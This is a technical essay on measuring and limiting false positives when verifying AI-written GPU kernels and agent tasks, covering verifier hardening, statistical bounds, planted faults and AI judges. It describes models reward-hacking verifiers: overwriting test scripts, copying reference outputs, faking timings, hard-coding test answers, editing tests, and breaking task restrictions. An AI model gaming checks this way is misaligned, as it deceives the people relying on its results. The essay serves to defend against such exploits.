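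On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, the gains were smaller. Gemini's attack success rate fell from 50% to 39% with published exploits and from 39% to 17% with its own. These tasks share less code, so one repair protects fewer of them. The most effective published exploit leaves a program running in the background that waits for the test script to appear and then overwrites it. This exploit succeeded 87% of the time before hardening and 73% after.

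Patching can also make a verifier weaker. Terminal Bench verifiers patched against a hacker that couldn't read the code were slightly easier to beat with published exploits than the originals. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the loop never discovered that kind of attack, and that the scripts it added gave the attacks more to hijack. Other flaws can't be fixed by patching the verifier. One task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

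### Patches that reject valid kernels

On KernelBench, the loop's final verifier accepted no valid kernels. One patch had disabled a Python module that attackers could use to inspect the verifier, but PyTorch's standard function for compiling custom kernels needs the same module. The problem went unnoticed in validation because, to save compute, the team had tested patches with the reference program in place of the solver. Honest kernels normally compile custom CUDA code, but the reference never does, so every patch passed.

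A second patch ran each timed call in a new thread. This broke kernels that set up their own connection to Nvidia's matrix library, since the connection doesn't carry over between threads.

In round 11, a fixer happened to test a custom kernel, saw it fail and narrowed the first patch. The verifier then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest kernels but only 22% of Opus's, because Opus tended to write kernels in the style that the second patch broke. Two rounds later, the loop had copied the broad version of the first patch back in from the pool. The team then showed the fixer one valid kernel that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let that kernel pass. With both patches relaxed, the verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's honest kernels and 92% of Opus's, about as many as before hardening, and it still blocked every attack.

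An earlier version of the verifier, from after round 5, did worse. It blocked all of Gemini's own exploits but accepted no valid kernels. When the team applied the same relaxation to it, 61% of those exploits succeeded. Much of its apparent security had come from rejecting nearly everything. An attack success rate is therefore informative only when reported with the share of valid solutions the same verifier accepts.

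On Terminal Bench, where a model did act as solver, the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, which asked the agent to debug a logistic regression, the fixer added a test that compared gradients with a reference. The test stopped programs from faking convergence but also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different objective. The hardening may still be worthwhile, because if ordinary false positives fell in the same proportion as Gemini's own exploits, the odds that an accepted solution is wrong would have halved.

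Zeng and colleagues added three more safeguards: a reviewer checks that a patch hasn't changed what the task asks for, the verifier has to accept a collection of known valid solutions, and a fresh solver has to pass without help. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 93.1% of honest attempts before hardening and 91.2% after it. When the team removed all three checks, the figure fell to 71.2%. With one patch, all 11 stored solutions still passed, but a new one that kept part of its code in another file failed. Only the fresh solver exposed this problem.

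### Fresh attacks on patched verifiers

The 0% on KernelBench was measured only against attackers that never adapted to the patches. Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and scored the same kernels against every version of the verifier. They argue that a patch couldn't have changed what the attackers wrote, because the attackers saw neither the verifier's code nor any results. That is correct for attackers of this kind, but many kernel searches return error messages and timings to the model, and a model that learns why one trick failed can try another.

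The test also used only one task, matrix multiplication, which can reveal flaws in the shared code but not flaws specific to other tasks, such as the ReLU task's lack of negative inputs. The 12× threshold excluded exploits with believable speedups, so a kernel that skipped half of its work and ran twice as fast would have counted as a failed attack.

Zeng and colleagues ran new attacks against 53 hardened KernelBench tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. Before any patching, they isolated the verifier by running it in a separate environment that received only the files the task required, and they measured running time in a separate process. An attack counted as successful only if it achieved a speedup of at least 10× and a language model confirmed that it was an exploit. The table shows success rates per attempt for attackers that had to find their own exploits.

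| Attacker | Verifier's code | Original | Isolated | Isolated and patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden | 85.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Hidden | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hidden | 50.9% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Visible | 95.6% | 96.9% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Visible | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Visible | 64.2% | 74.2% | 44.0% |

The earlier result roughly holds for attackers that can't see the code, though nearly all of the protection came from isolation and little from patching. Attackers that could read the code still succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts. Within three attempts, they beat the patched verifier on 76% to 91% of tasks.

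The patched verifier is therefore secure mainly while its code stays secret. Zeng and colleagues plan to release their hardened verifiers, and later models may be trained on the code or find it online. A long search with feedback could also gradually reveal some of the same information through rejected kernels.

In one task, the loop stopped too early. The kernel had to average a large array along one dimension. The hacker first overwrote the reference's saved outputs with zeros and returned zeros itself. After the first patch, it read the saved outputs and returned them. After the second, it modified the reference program. After the third, it gave correct results during the correctness check and zeros during timing. The fourth patch made the verifier check every timed output, but the inputs never changed, so the hacker computed the answer once and returned it each time. The fifth patch supplied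 new inputs for every run. Three more attacks failed, and the loop labelled the task "robust". In the later evaluation, Opus 5 beat the verifier by doing the calculation on the CPU while the GPU ran a few tiny operations, so the GPU timer recorded almost nothing.

More rounds of patching help, with diminishing returns. On Terminal Bench, Opus 5 with access to the code succeeded in 96% of attempts after isolation, 77% after two rounds of patching, 67% after ten and 63% after fifteen. Hardening a KernelBench task took about $4.42 in model fees, not counting some of the reviewing. A team could afford to run the loop for much longer, but it would still miss any exploit that its hacker is unable to find.

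### What zero successes can prove

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability r, independently of the others. All n attacks then fail with probability (1 − r)^n. The largest r that is still reasonably compatible with n failures is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if an event does not occur in n trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of AI models. The approximation is poor when n is very small, so the table uses the exact formula.

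| Result without a success | n | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks that end a hacker–fixer loop | 3 | 63% |
| Planted bugs that got past the verifier in *The Correctness Illusion* | 9 | 28% |
| Gemini's own exploits against Zhong and colleagues' patched verifier | 49 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's own exploits against Zeng and colleagues' patched verifier | 159 | 1.9% |

Zero successes in 49 attacks is thus compatible with a success rate near 6%. At that rate, at least one of 300 attacks would almost certainly succeed.

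The 133 attacks with published exploits came from only 15 exploits, with about nine attempts each, and a patch that blocks an exploit tends to block all nine. If the sample size is therefore 15 rather than 133, the bound for a new exploit is 18%, instead of the tighter bound of about 2.2% that comes from counting every attack separately.

### Attackers and ordinary attempts

None of these rates estimates q for ordinary attempts, because the attackers were told to cheat. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured how often coding agents cheat without being told to. The agents received 154 hard programming problems, along with test files that they could read and edit.

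On the 145 clearly specified problems, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 wrote test answers into its program once (0.7%) and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 did so three times (2.1%). Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never did, but it altered the tests once. These rates overstate how often the exploits worked, since two of Claude Code's three programs still failed the visible tests.

The other nine problems were ambiguous or had faulty tests. One has a huge number of correct answers for the input 1, but its tests accept only the pair (20250126, 1). On these problems, Codex hard-coded answers in four of nine runs, Claude Code in three and Gemini in two. Nine problems are a small sample, but the result suggests false negatives can cause false positives, because cheating may be the only way to pass a verifier that rejects correct solutions. An over-strict patch could therefore raise q as well as reject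 valid kernels.

Attackers can also miss errors that occur in ordinary attempts, so a verifier that withstands every deliberate attack could still accept many accidental bugs. For example, GPT-5.5 was trying to write a correct kernel when it wrote one that computes a variance slightly inaccurately. An attacker looking for a 10× speedup would have no reason to introduce that error.

### An audit of 90,000 attempts

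The direct way to estimate q is to sample attempts exactly as the real search does and count the false positives. q can be no higher than about 1 in 30,000 if the fastest of 300 kernels is to be wrong at most 1% of the time. By the rule of three, showing that q is this low takes about 90,000 attempts with no false positives. A full search of KernelBench, with 300 attempts at each of its 250 tasks, makes only 75,000 attempts.

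A verifier that only just meets the target would nearly always fail this audit, because 90,000 attempts would contain three false positives on average. To have an 80% chance of passing, the verifier needs a q of about 1 in 400,000. The team could instead plan a longer audit that allows one false positive in about 142,000 attempts, or two in about 189,000.

Someone also has to determine which attempts are wrong. Only accepted attempts can be false positives, so if the verifier accepts a fifth of all attempts, 18,000 kernels need checking. A stricter verifier can do the first pass. *A Contract-Grade Verifier* applied one to 2,638 kernels, of which KernelBench's original check had accepted 2,472. The stricter verifier rejected 1,487 of those 2,472, and it accepted only 14 kernels that KernelBench had rejected. Some of the 1,487 fail only on extreme inputs, so not all of them are false positives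 for every purpose, but an auditor can start with them.

If the second check catches only half of the false positives, the audit has to be twice as large, and an audit of any size will miss false positives that fall in a blind spot both checks share.

The number of tasks also limits what the audit can show. Suppose a team makes 360 attempts at each of 250 tasks and finds no exploitable task. By the rule of three, up to 1.2% of similar new tasks could still have an easy exploit. An average q of 1 in 30,000 limits the share of false winners across all tasks to 1%, but the share for any single task can be higher.

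### Stronger attackers as a substitute

Few teams can audit 90,000 attempts, so they need evidence that tells them more per trial. Kaur gives a way to compare trials. Suppose an attack would succeed with probability u against an unsafe system and s against a safe one. After n failures, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of

((1 − u) / (1 − s))^n.

One failed attack cuts the odds to a ninth if u is 90% and s is 10%, but a similar reduction takes about 4,400 failures if u is 0.1% and s is 0.05%. How much a failure tells us depends on the gap between u and s, so an attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of system gives no information when it fails, however strong it is.

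For verifiers, this favours attackers that can read the code. If such an attacker would beat a flawed verifier in 60% of attempts, it has only a 1% chance of failing five times in a row. On most of Zeng and colleagues' hardened tasks, the attackers haven't yet had such a run of failures.

To estimate q from attack results, a team also has to assume how often ordinary attempts hit exploits relative to attacks. If ordinary attempts hit them at most a thousandth as often, 90 failed attacks would support the same bound as 90,000 ordinary attempts that hit no exploit. The factor of a thousand is invented, and a team would have to measure the real one, for example by running both kinds of attempt on a verifier with a known flaw. The factor may also change with each new model, and the bound doesn't cover accidental bugs that the verifier misses.

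### Narrowing what has to be sampled

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines proof with sampling. In its example, a solver proves that a safety monitor is correct for all inputs below 50. Testing can then be limited to the other 0.57% of inputs the monitor receives, where each run is about 176 times as informative as a run on a random input.

In general, if proof covers all but a fraction w of cases, bounding the overall failure rate at τ takes about 3w/τ clean samples instead of 3/τ. In the monitor example, a bound of 1 in 30,000 would take about 515 runs instead of 90,000.

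Their tool works on programs with whole-number inputs, so it can't check GPU kernels, but the same arithmetic applies to an audit of a verifier. Suppose the verifier accepts 20% of attempts, and a proof system such as LARK proves 95% of the accepted kernels correct. The unproved kernels make up 1% of attempts, so w is 0.01 and the audit needs only 900 of them. Errors the proof doesn't cover, such as a false timing, would still need a separate check.

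Isolation narrows the problem in a similar way. If the reference runs in a separate process, an auditor doesn't have to estimate how often kernels would copy the reference's answer. Other routes to a false positive can remain open, as Opus's use of the main processor showed.

### Planting wrong kernels

Auditors can also deliberately give the verifier kernels they know to be wrong. The share it accepts estimates f, the false acceptance rate, for errors of that kind. Few of a strong model's attempts are wrong, but software can plant as many errors as auditors need. Du and colleagues used 124 rules that each make one small change, such as swapping a plus for a minus or deleting a point where threads wait for each other. They also cut the time to compile each altered kernel from about 200 seconds to 0.084 seconds.

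At that speed, 90,000 altered kernels would take about two hours to compile. The harder question is whether the planted errors resemble real ones. If a fraction w_j of a model's wrong kernels contain errors of type j, and the verifier accepts a fraction f_j of those, then

f = Σ_j w_j·f_j.

The standard KernelBench check misses 8.7% of arithmetic faults and 78.6% of precision faults. If 90% of a model's wrong kernels had arithmetic faults and the rest had precision faults, f would be 15.7%. If the two types were equally common, f would be 43.7%.

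As a small check of realism, Du and colleagues asked a model to write optimised kernels for 60 tasks. Of the three that were wrong, one didn't compile and two had errors of types that the rules already covered. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), which describes a method for testing low-precision kernels, adds nine historical bugs to its planted faults for the same reason. It also warns that faults planted in the same kernel aren't independent, so thousands of them may provide less information than their number suggests.

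Planted faults are more reliable for comparing verifiers, because every verifier is tested on the same set. Du and colleagues found that KernelBench-Verified's changes raised the fault detection rate by 8.5 percentage points, with 4.0 from its hidden inputs and 4.5 from its stricter tolerance. They also rebuilt the random testing method of *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* from its published description. Their version rejected correct kernels 107 times, because some inputs were so large that rounding errors exceeded the tolerance.

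Choosing inputs carefully worked better than making them larger or using more of them. Two inputs per task, chosen for the faults they expose, caught 98.0% of faults, while KernelBench's five random inputs caught 83.1%. The two inputs caught 94.8% of the faults that were not used to choose them.

Planted arithmetic faults don't test for deliberate exploits. *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a system that covers both. The lab's pipeline generates kernels in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, to train a small model. Two offline auditors test the pipeline's two verifiers. One prepares cases with known answers: correct kernels, broken kernels, and deceptive kernels built to pass without doing the task. The other runs these cases and counts each verifier's false positives and false negatives.

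The lab doesn't give the error rates it found. If the verifier rejects all 300 independent broken kernels in such a collection, f is below about 1% for kernels of that kind. Accepting 300 independent correct kernels puts the same limit on the false-negative rate. A much smaller collection is enough to catch a patch that makes the verifier reject kernels written in a common way. For example, rerunning a single correct kernel with custom CUDA code after every patch would have exposed the fault that made Zhong and colleagues' verifier reject every valid kernel.

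## Choosing the number of attempts and rechecking the winner

A team that has an estimate of q, or an upper limit on it, can work out how many attempts to make. A slow, careful check that runs only on the fastest few kernels lets the team make many more attempts at the same risk.

### The best k when the fastest kernel wins

Suppose the gain from a correct winner grows as ln k, so that each doubling of the number of attempts adds the same amount. Suppose also that any false positive beats every correct kernel, and that a false winner is worth nothing. The expected gain is then

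V(k) = (1 − q)^k · ln k.

One more attempt lowers the first factor by a fraction q and raises the second by a fraction of about 1/(k ln k). The best k is where the two are equal, so

k · ln k ≈ 1/q.

For q = 1%, the best k is about 29. The expected gain is then 2.52, compared with 0.28 after 300 attempts. Even at the best k, the winner is a false positive 25% of the time.

The peak is broad, so a team that misjudges q by a factor of two, and so makes 17 or 51 attempts, loses only about 5% or 6% of the possible gain. The best k also depends on how the gains grow with k. If they grow as the square root of ln k, roughly as they do when speeds are normally distributed, the best k is 17.

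If a false winner does damage that costs c, the expected gain becomes

(1 − q)^k · ln k − c · [1 − (1 − q)^k],

and the best k satisfies k(ln k + c) ≈ 1/q. The table measures the cost against 3.4, the gain from a correct winner after 29 attempts.

| Cost of a false winner | Best k, q = 1% | Best k, q = 0.1% | Best k, q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 | 190 | 1,380 |
| The gain from a correct winner (c = 3.4) | 16 | 122 | 980 |
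| Three times that gain (c = 10.1) | 8 | 70 | 610 |

At q = 1%, no number of attempts is worthwhile if the loss from a false winner exceeds about eleven times that gain. Any gain that the first attempt provides has the same effect as such a loss, because it is forfeited when the winner is false.

The limits that Stroebl and colleagues calculated for first-accepted selection depended on tasks differing in difficulty. Under best-of-k, even a single task has a best number of attempts, which a team can find from an audit. If 3,000 audited attempts contain no false positive, the rule of three puts q, the probability that an attempt is a false positive, below about 0.1%. That supports about 190 attempts when a false winner does no harm.

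### Rechecking from the top down

A team can check in two stages instead of making fewer attempts. The ordinary verifier tests every attempt and ranks the accepted kernels by speed. A slower, independent check then tests those kernels, fastest first, until one passes.

With k = 300 and q = 1%, about three kernels are false, and if they are the fastest, the second check has to catch all of them. Suppose it misses 5% of false kernels. Each attempt then has a 0.05% chance of being false and getting past both checks. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the 300 does so is

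1 − (1 − 0.0005)^300 ≈ 14%,

compared with 95% without the second check. The best k rises from 29 to about 340, so 300 attempts is now a reasonable number.

The second check runs only about four times, so it can be far slower than the verifier, and it can also be strict. If it rejects a tenth of correct kernels, the loss in kernel speed is about the same as from making a tenth fewer attempts. But its results have to be kept out of the search. If they are fed back to the model, the second check becomes part of the verifier, and later attempts can be tailored to pass it. The team should also re-time the kernel that passes, because selection inflates its measured speed.

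*CompoundingKernel*, which describes Amazon's kernel-writing system, gives an example of strict checking leading to a slower kernel. The system runs twelve checks on each kernel before submitting it to the public site of the benchmark SOL-ExecBench. On one problem, the fastest kernel was correct at every required size but overflowed on extreme inputs. The team temporarily replaced it with a slower one, which reduced the speed from 1.62 times the baseline to about 0.48 times. The agents that wrote the kernels never saw the site's results, so the site served as a further independent check. It marked the final kernels for all 235 problems correct.

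A second check can also test the kernel under conditions closer to real use. *FastKernels* (2026) puts winning kernels into complete AI models, first all together and then as a smaller set that still works. It compares the resulting change in each model's output with that model's normal variation between runs. One model, OpenFold3, gives identical outputs every time but amplifies tiny numerical differences, so the benchmark makes a harmless change to the rounding and uses the resulting variation as the baseline.

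The second check may also have faults. Agarwal and colleagues found ten measurement errors in 19 experiments. In one, a validator reported "100% cheated" when it had tested nothing. Two errors hid real speedups. Running a hand-written, known-good kernel through the whole process exposed four of the ten. A team can also run a known-bad kernel to confirm that the check still rejects it.

### When repeating a check helps

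The 14% figure assumes that the second check's misses are independent and that every false kernel is equally likely to get through. Running the same check twice helps only if its misses vary between runs. If each false kernel has a 5% chance of passing each time, two runs let through 0.25%, and the chance of a false winner falls from 14% to 0.7%. If 5% of false kernels always pass and the rest never do, the second run changes nothing. For example, the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged would pass any number of repetitions with inputs between 0 and 1.

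Repeating a check helps when something varies between runs. In the summer of 2026, GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers, held a competition for fast QR factorisation, which splits a matrix into two simpler ones. The winning kernel ran 107 times as fast as the baseline. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) retested the five fastest entries with the competition's checker and tolerances, on 1,050 test cases they produced with its input generator.

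| Place | Failures in the competition's 12 scored cases | Failures in 1,050 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 155 |
| 2 | 0 | 46 |
| 3 | 0 | 327 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 357 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 |

A top-down recheck would have rejected all five entries without finding a winner. Luck is unlikely to explain the original passes, because entries had to pass 34 cases in total, and a kernel that fails 155 of 1,050 cases would pass 34 drawn at random from that set only about 0.4% of the time. Four of the five kernels detected certain kinds of matrix built by the generator and ran special code for them at the sizes that counted towards the score. One checked four matrices in a batch and, if they looked nearly degenerate in the expected way, processed only 768 of the 1,024 columns. One entry's developer reported running nearly 2,000 experiments with AI agents in fifteen days.

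Changing the test conditions can expose a bug in far fewer calls than repeating the same test. *Omokage* (2026), a study of AI-written GPU programs for scientific computing, includes a kernel with a race between threads. The kernel gave a wrong answer in 3 of 50,350 calls on an otherwise idle GPU, but in 11.9% of calls when four processes shared the GPU. At those rates, a tester would need about 50,000 calls on the idle GPU to have a 95% chance of catching the bug, but only 24 on the shared one.

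### When more AI judges lower precision

A team may use language models as judges for the second check, and have several vote. Whether this helps depends on how the judges' errors are related. Let F_j be the probability that a majority of j judges accepts a wrong solution, and T_j the probability that it accepts a correct one. Iyengar proved that, with many attempts and a random choice among the accepted ones, j votes give lower precision than one vote exactly when

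F_j / F_1 > T_j / T_1.

In other words, voting does harm if it raises the acceptance of wrong solutions by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

This can happen because a majority vote amplifies whichever verdict a single judge is more likely to give. A majority of nine judges accepts a wrong solution 95% of the time if each judge has a 75% chance of accepting it, but only 5% of the time if each has a 25% chance. In Iyengar's example, a judge has a 75% chance of accepting each of 60% of the wrong solutions and a 5% chance of accepting each of the other 40%. Every judge accepts the same 90% of correct solutions and rejects the rest. With a solve rate of 40%, precision is 56% with one judge and falls towards 50% as the number of judges grows.

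Iyengar then tested the condition on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with votes drawn from a pool of eight judges. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. The condition therefore held. Nine votes lowered the limiting precision on 61% of the problems, but the average limiting precision hardly changed, and the measured success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the harm was mainly wasted computing.

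On GPQA's science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, raised the acceptance of correct answers by 7%, and added 4.8 points to the success rate at 64 attempts. A team therefore can't assume whether voting will help with kernels without measuring it.

### Two judges on 453 fast kernels

Zhang and colleagues' audit of 453 fast kernels shows how far two judges can differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judged each kernel separately, and both received the reference program, the kernel and its measured speedup.

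| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it | 6 |
| Only Claude flagged it | 8 |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

People then reviewed the six kernels that both had flagged. Two were legitimate, because they only fixed the length of a loop to a size given in the task. The judges' instructions had asked whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs, which is stricter than the benchmark requires. Zhang and colleagues classed the other four as exploits:

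- Kimi K2.6's loss function, which used the row's number instead of the column's, ran at 8.3× PyTorch's speed.
- A running product from GPT-5.5 stopped as soon as the product reached zero (4.3×).
- A network layer from Gemini 3 Flash replaced a calculated length with a constant, which is right unless one of its groups is empty (1.1×).
- A recurrent network from Claude Sonnet 4.6 started from zeros instead of random numbers (1.02×).

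Two of these speedups are far too small to look suspicious, so rechecking only unusually fast kernels would have missed them. Both judges also flagged work by their own model, so neither showed a blanket bias towards it in these cases.

The running product is a doubtful case. The loop stops only when the product is exactly zero, and zero times any finite number is still zero. As GPT-5.5 observed, only an infinite or invalid number later in the row would change the result. Claude was wrong to say that the kernel would fail on inputs of 1 or more. The speedup does depend on the test inputs, because the product of thousands of numbers between 0 and 1 soon rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Of the four, only the loss function seems likely to be badly wrong on ordinary data.

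Requiring both judges to agree also excluded real errors. The eight kernels that only Claude flagged had incorrect algebra, so GPT-5.5 missed eight of the twelve faulty kernels that Claude found. Most of GPT-5.5's 34 flags concerned the handling of invalid numbers and similar edge cases. The false share among the 453 kernels is 0.2% counting only the loss function, 0.9% counting all four exploits, and 2.6% counting those four and Claude's eight. The true share could be higher, because both judges may have missed other faults, as language models often did in the mathematics study by Rao and colleagues.

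A better rule for choosing a winner would be to have a person review any kernel that either judge flags. That would have meant 48 reviews here instead of six.

Flags can be wrong in more obvious ways. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* is a participant's account of METR's Kernel Reward Hacking Challenge, which asks for a fast running-sum kernel and uses Claude to detect cheating. The participant added a standard setting that can hide memory delays. The kernel passed the correctness tests, and Claude's written review described it as legitimate, but the system still reported reward hacking and barred it from the leaderboard. The kernel was also slightly slower than the participant's earlier version, so the setting had given it no speed advantage. The contradiction suggests a fault in how the system turned the review into a verdict, although the participant didn't establish the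 cause. A false flag does little harm when a team is picking one kernel out of 300, because the team can use the next one, but on a public leaderboard it disqualifies someone's honest work, so participants need the reason for a rejection and a way to appeal.

### Planning from a small labelled pilot

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, chooses how much to sample and how much to check. It needs a pilot, usually with 32 attempts at each task in a set. Each attempt must have the verifier's verdict and a label for whether it is actually correct. From these, SPLIT estimates how solve rates and verifier errors vary between tasks, and how often repeated verdicts on the same attempt agree. It then predicts the success rate for each combination of models, attempts and judge votes, or of attempts and pass marks, that fits the budget, and picks the best.

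On tasks outside the pilot, SPLIT fell 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points short of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. Always using nine judge votes lost 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA, while always using one vote lost 0.1 and 2.6.

Checking can lower the success rate when there are few attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an AI judge with a pass mark of 0.5 reduced the success rate of single attempts from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct repairs and there was no other attempt to use instead. SPLIT used no judge for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

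The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because an error that affects all the options equally doesn't change their order. In one test on mathematics problems, its largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points, but its choices lost only 0.54 points. Ignoring the correlations between errors raised that loss to 1.69.

Iyengar did not test the planner on GPU kernels, and several of its limits matter for them:

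- When the top-scoring attempt wins, as in kernel searches, its forecasts were less accurate than a simple curve fitted to the pilot, with average errors of 3.3 and 1.6 points.
- It treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, so it would choose too many attempts if false winners do damage.
- It doesn't model near-copies among the attempts, which are common in searches with feedback.
- The pilot has to resemble later use. When Iyengar used small pilots made up of the oldest software agents, every forecasting method badly underestimated the newer ones.

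Rare exploits are the hardest to find with a pilot. If an exploit occurs once in 30,000 attempts, a pilot with 32 attempts at each of 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it. A search with 300 attempts per task would still produce a false winner on about 1% of tasks. A pilot can therefore help a team choose k, but the team still has to check the winner.

### What a published result should state

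Readers need the number of attempts to interpret a best-of-k score. If five of 100 winners turn out to be false, q is about 1% if there were five attempts per task, but only about 0.02% if there were 300. A published result should state:

- k, and whether later attempts could learn from earlier ones
- the selection rule, including what replaces a disqualified winner
- who audited the winners, and how
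- how many they disqualified, and why
- the scores before and after the audit.

The reasons for disqualification matter because audits use different criteria. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* applied its strict checks to 213 kernels from Sakana AI's archive, and all of them failed, mainly because they handled only 32-bit numbers. When the precision requirement was ignored, 43 failed, most often because they worked at only one size. Only one failed the check for wrong values. The number of disqualified kernels could therefore be 213, 43 or 1, depending on which checks are counted.

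Reports from 2026 vary widely in how much of this they include. Zhang and colleagues come closest to including all of it. They stated k and the selection rule, named their judges, described each exploit, and published average speedups under both the old and new methods. They also separated the effect of the hidden tests from that of the faster baseline.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports two optimisation tasks differently. For a kernel task, its results table gives Mythos 5's "best speedup", 430.93×, without the number of attempts or disqualifications. For a task on speeding up the training of a small language model, it gives an average over about 30 trials, 69.61× for Mythos 5, and says that a small number of invalid trials were excluded. Anthropic had found that earlier scores on that task depended on which processor a run used, so it repeated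 the task for ten models and printed the old scores next to the new ones. Claude Opus 4.7's score, for example, rose from 34.77× to 50.67×. An average is also harder to distort than a maximum, because one fake result among 30 trials can set the maximum but has only a thirtieth of the weight in the average.

Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 disclosed more about the kernel task. It showed the spread of scores across attempts and stated that the headline figure, 252.42×, was the maximum. It also dropped two versions of the task that restricted which optimisations were allowed. The software around the model repeatedly prompted it to do more, which often led it to break the restrictions, and the grader accepted the results.

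Leaderboards tend to report how many submissions they reject. Baslak and colleagues give full counts for their kernel competitions before and after they added new defences. The developers of SOL-ExecBench rejected 589 submissions from their own agents, or 14.5%, according to *CompoundingKernel*. GSO, a benchmark for speeding up real software, added an AI detector that follows a written rubric. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that up to 30% of a model's attempts were exploits that the correctness tests had missed. These rates cover submissions or attempts, but a reader comparing models needs to know how many winners were false and how far the scores fell without them.

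Auditing every result takes a lot of work. One engineer runs a live kernel benchmark alone, publishes the full record of every agent's run, and lists a result only after it passes an audit assisted by an AI judge. In a request on the funding site Manifund, the engineer reports having disqualified several impressive-looking results. The request sets aside $5,000 of a $15,000 budget for the engineer's time, most of which goes into these audits. The published records let outsiders repeat an audit when someone discovers a new exploit.
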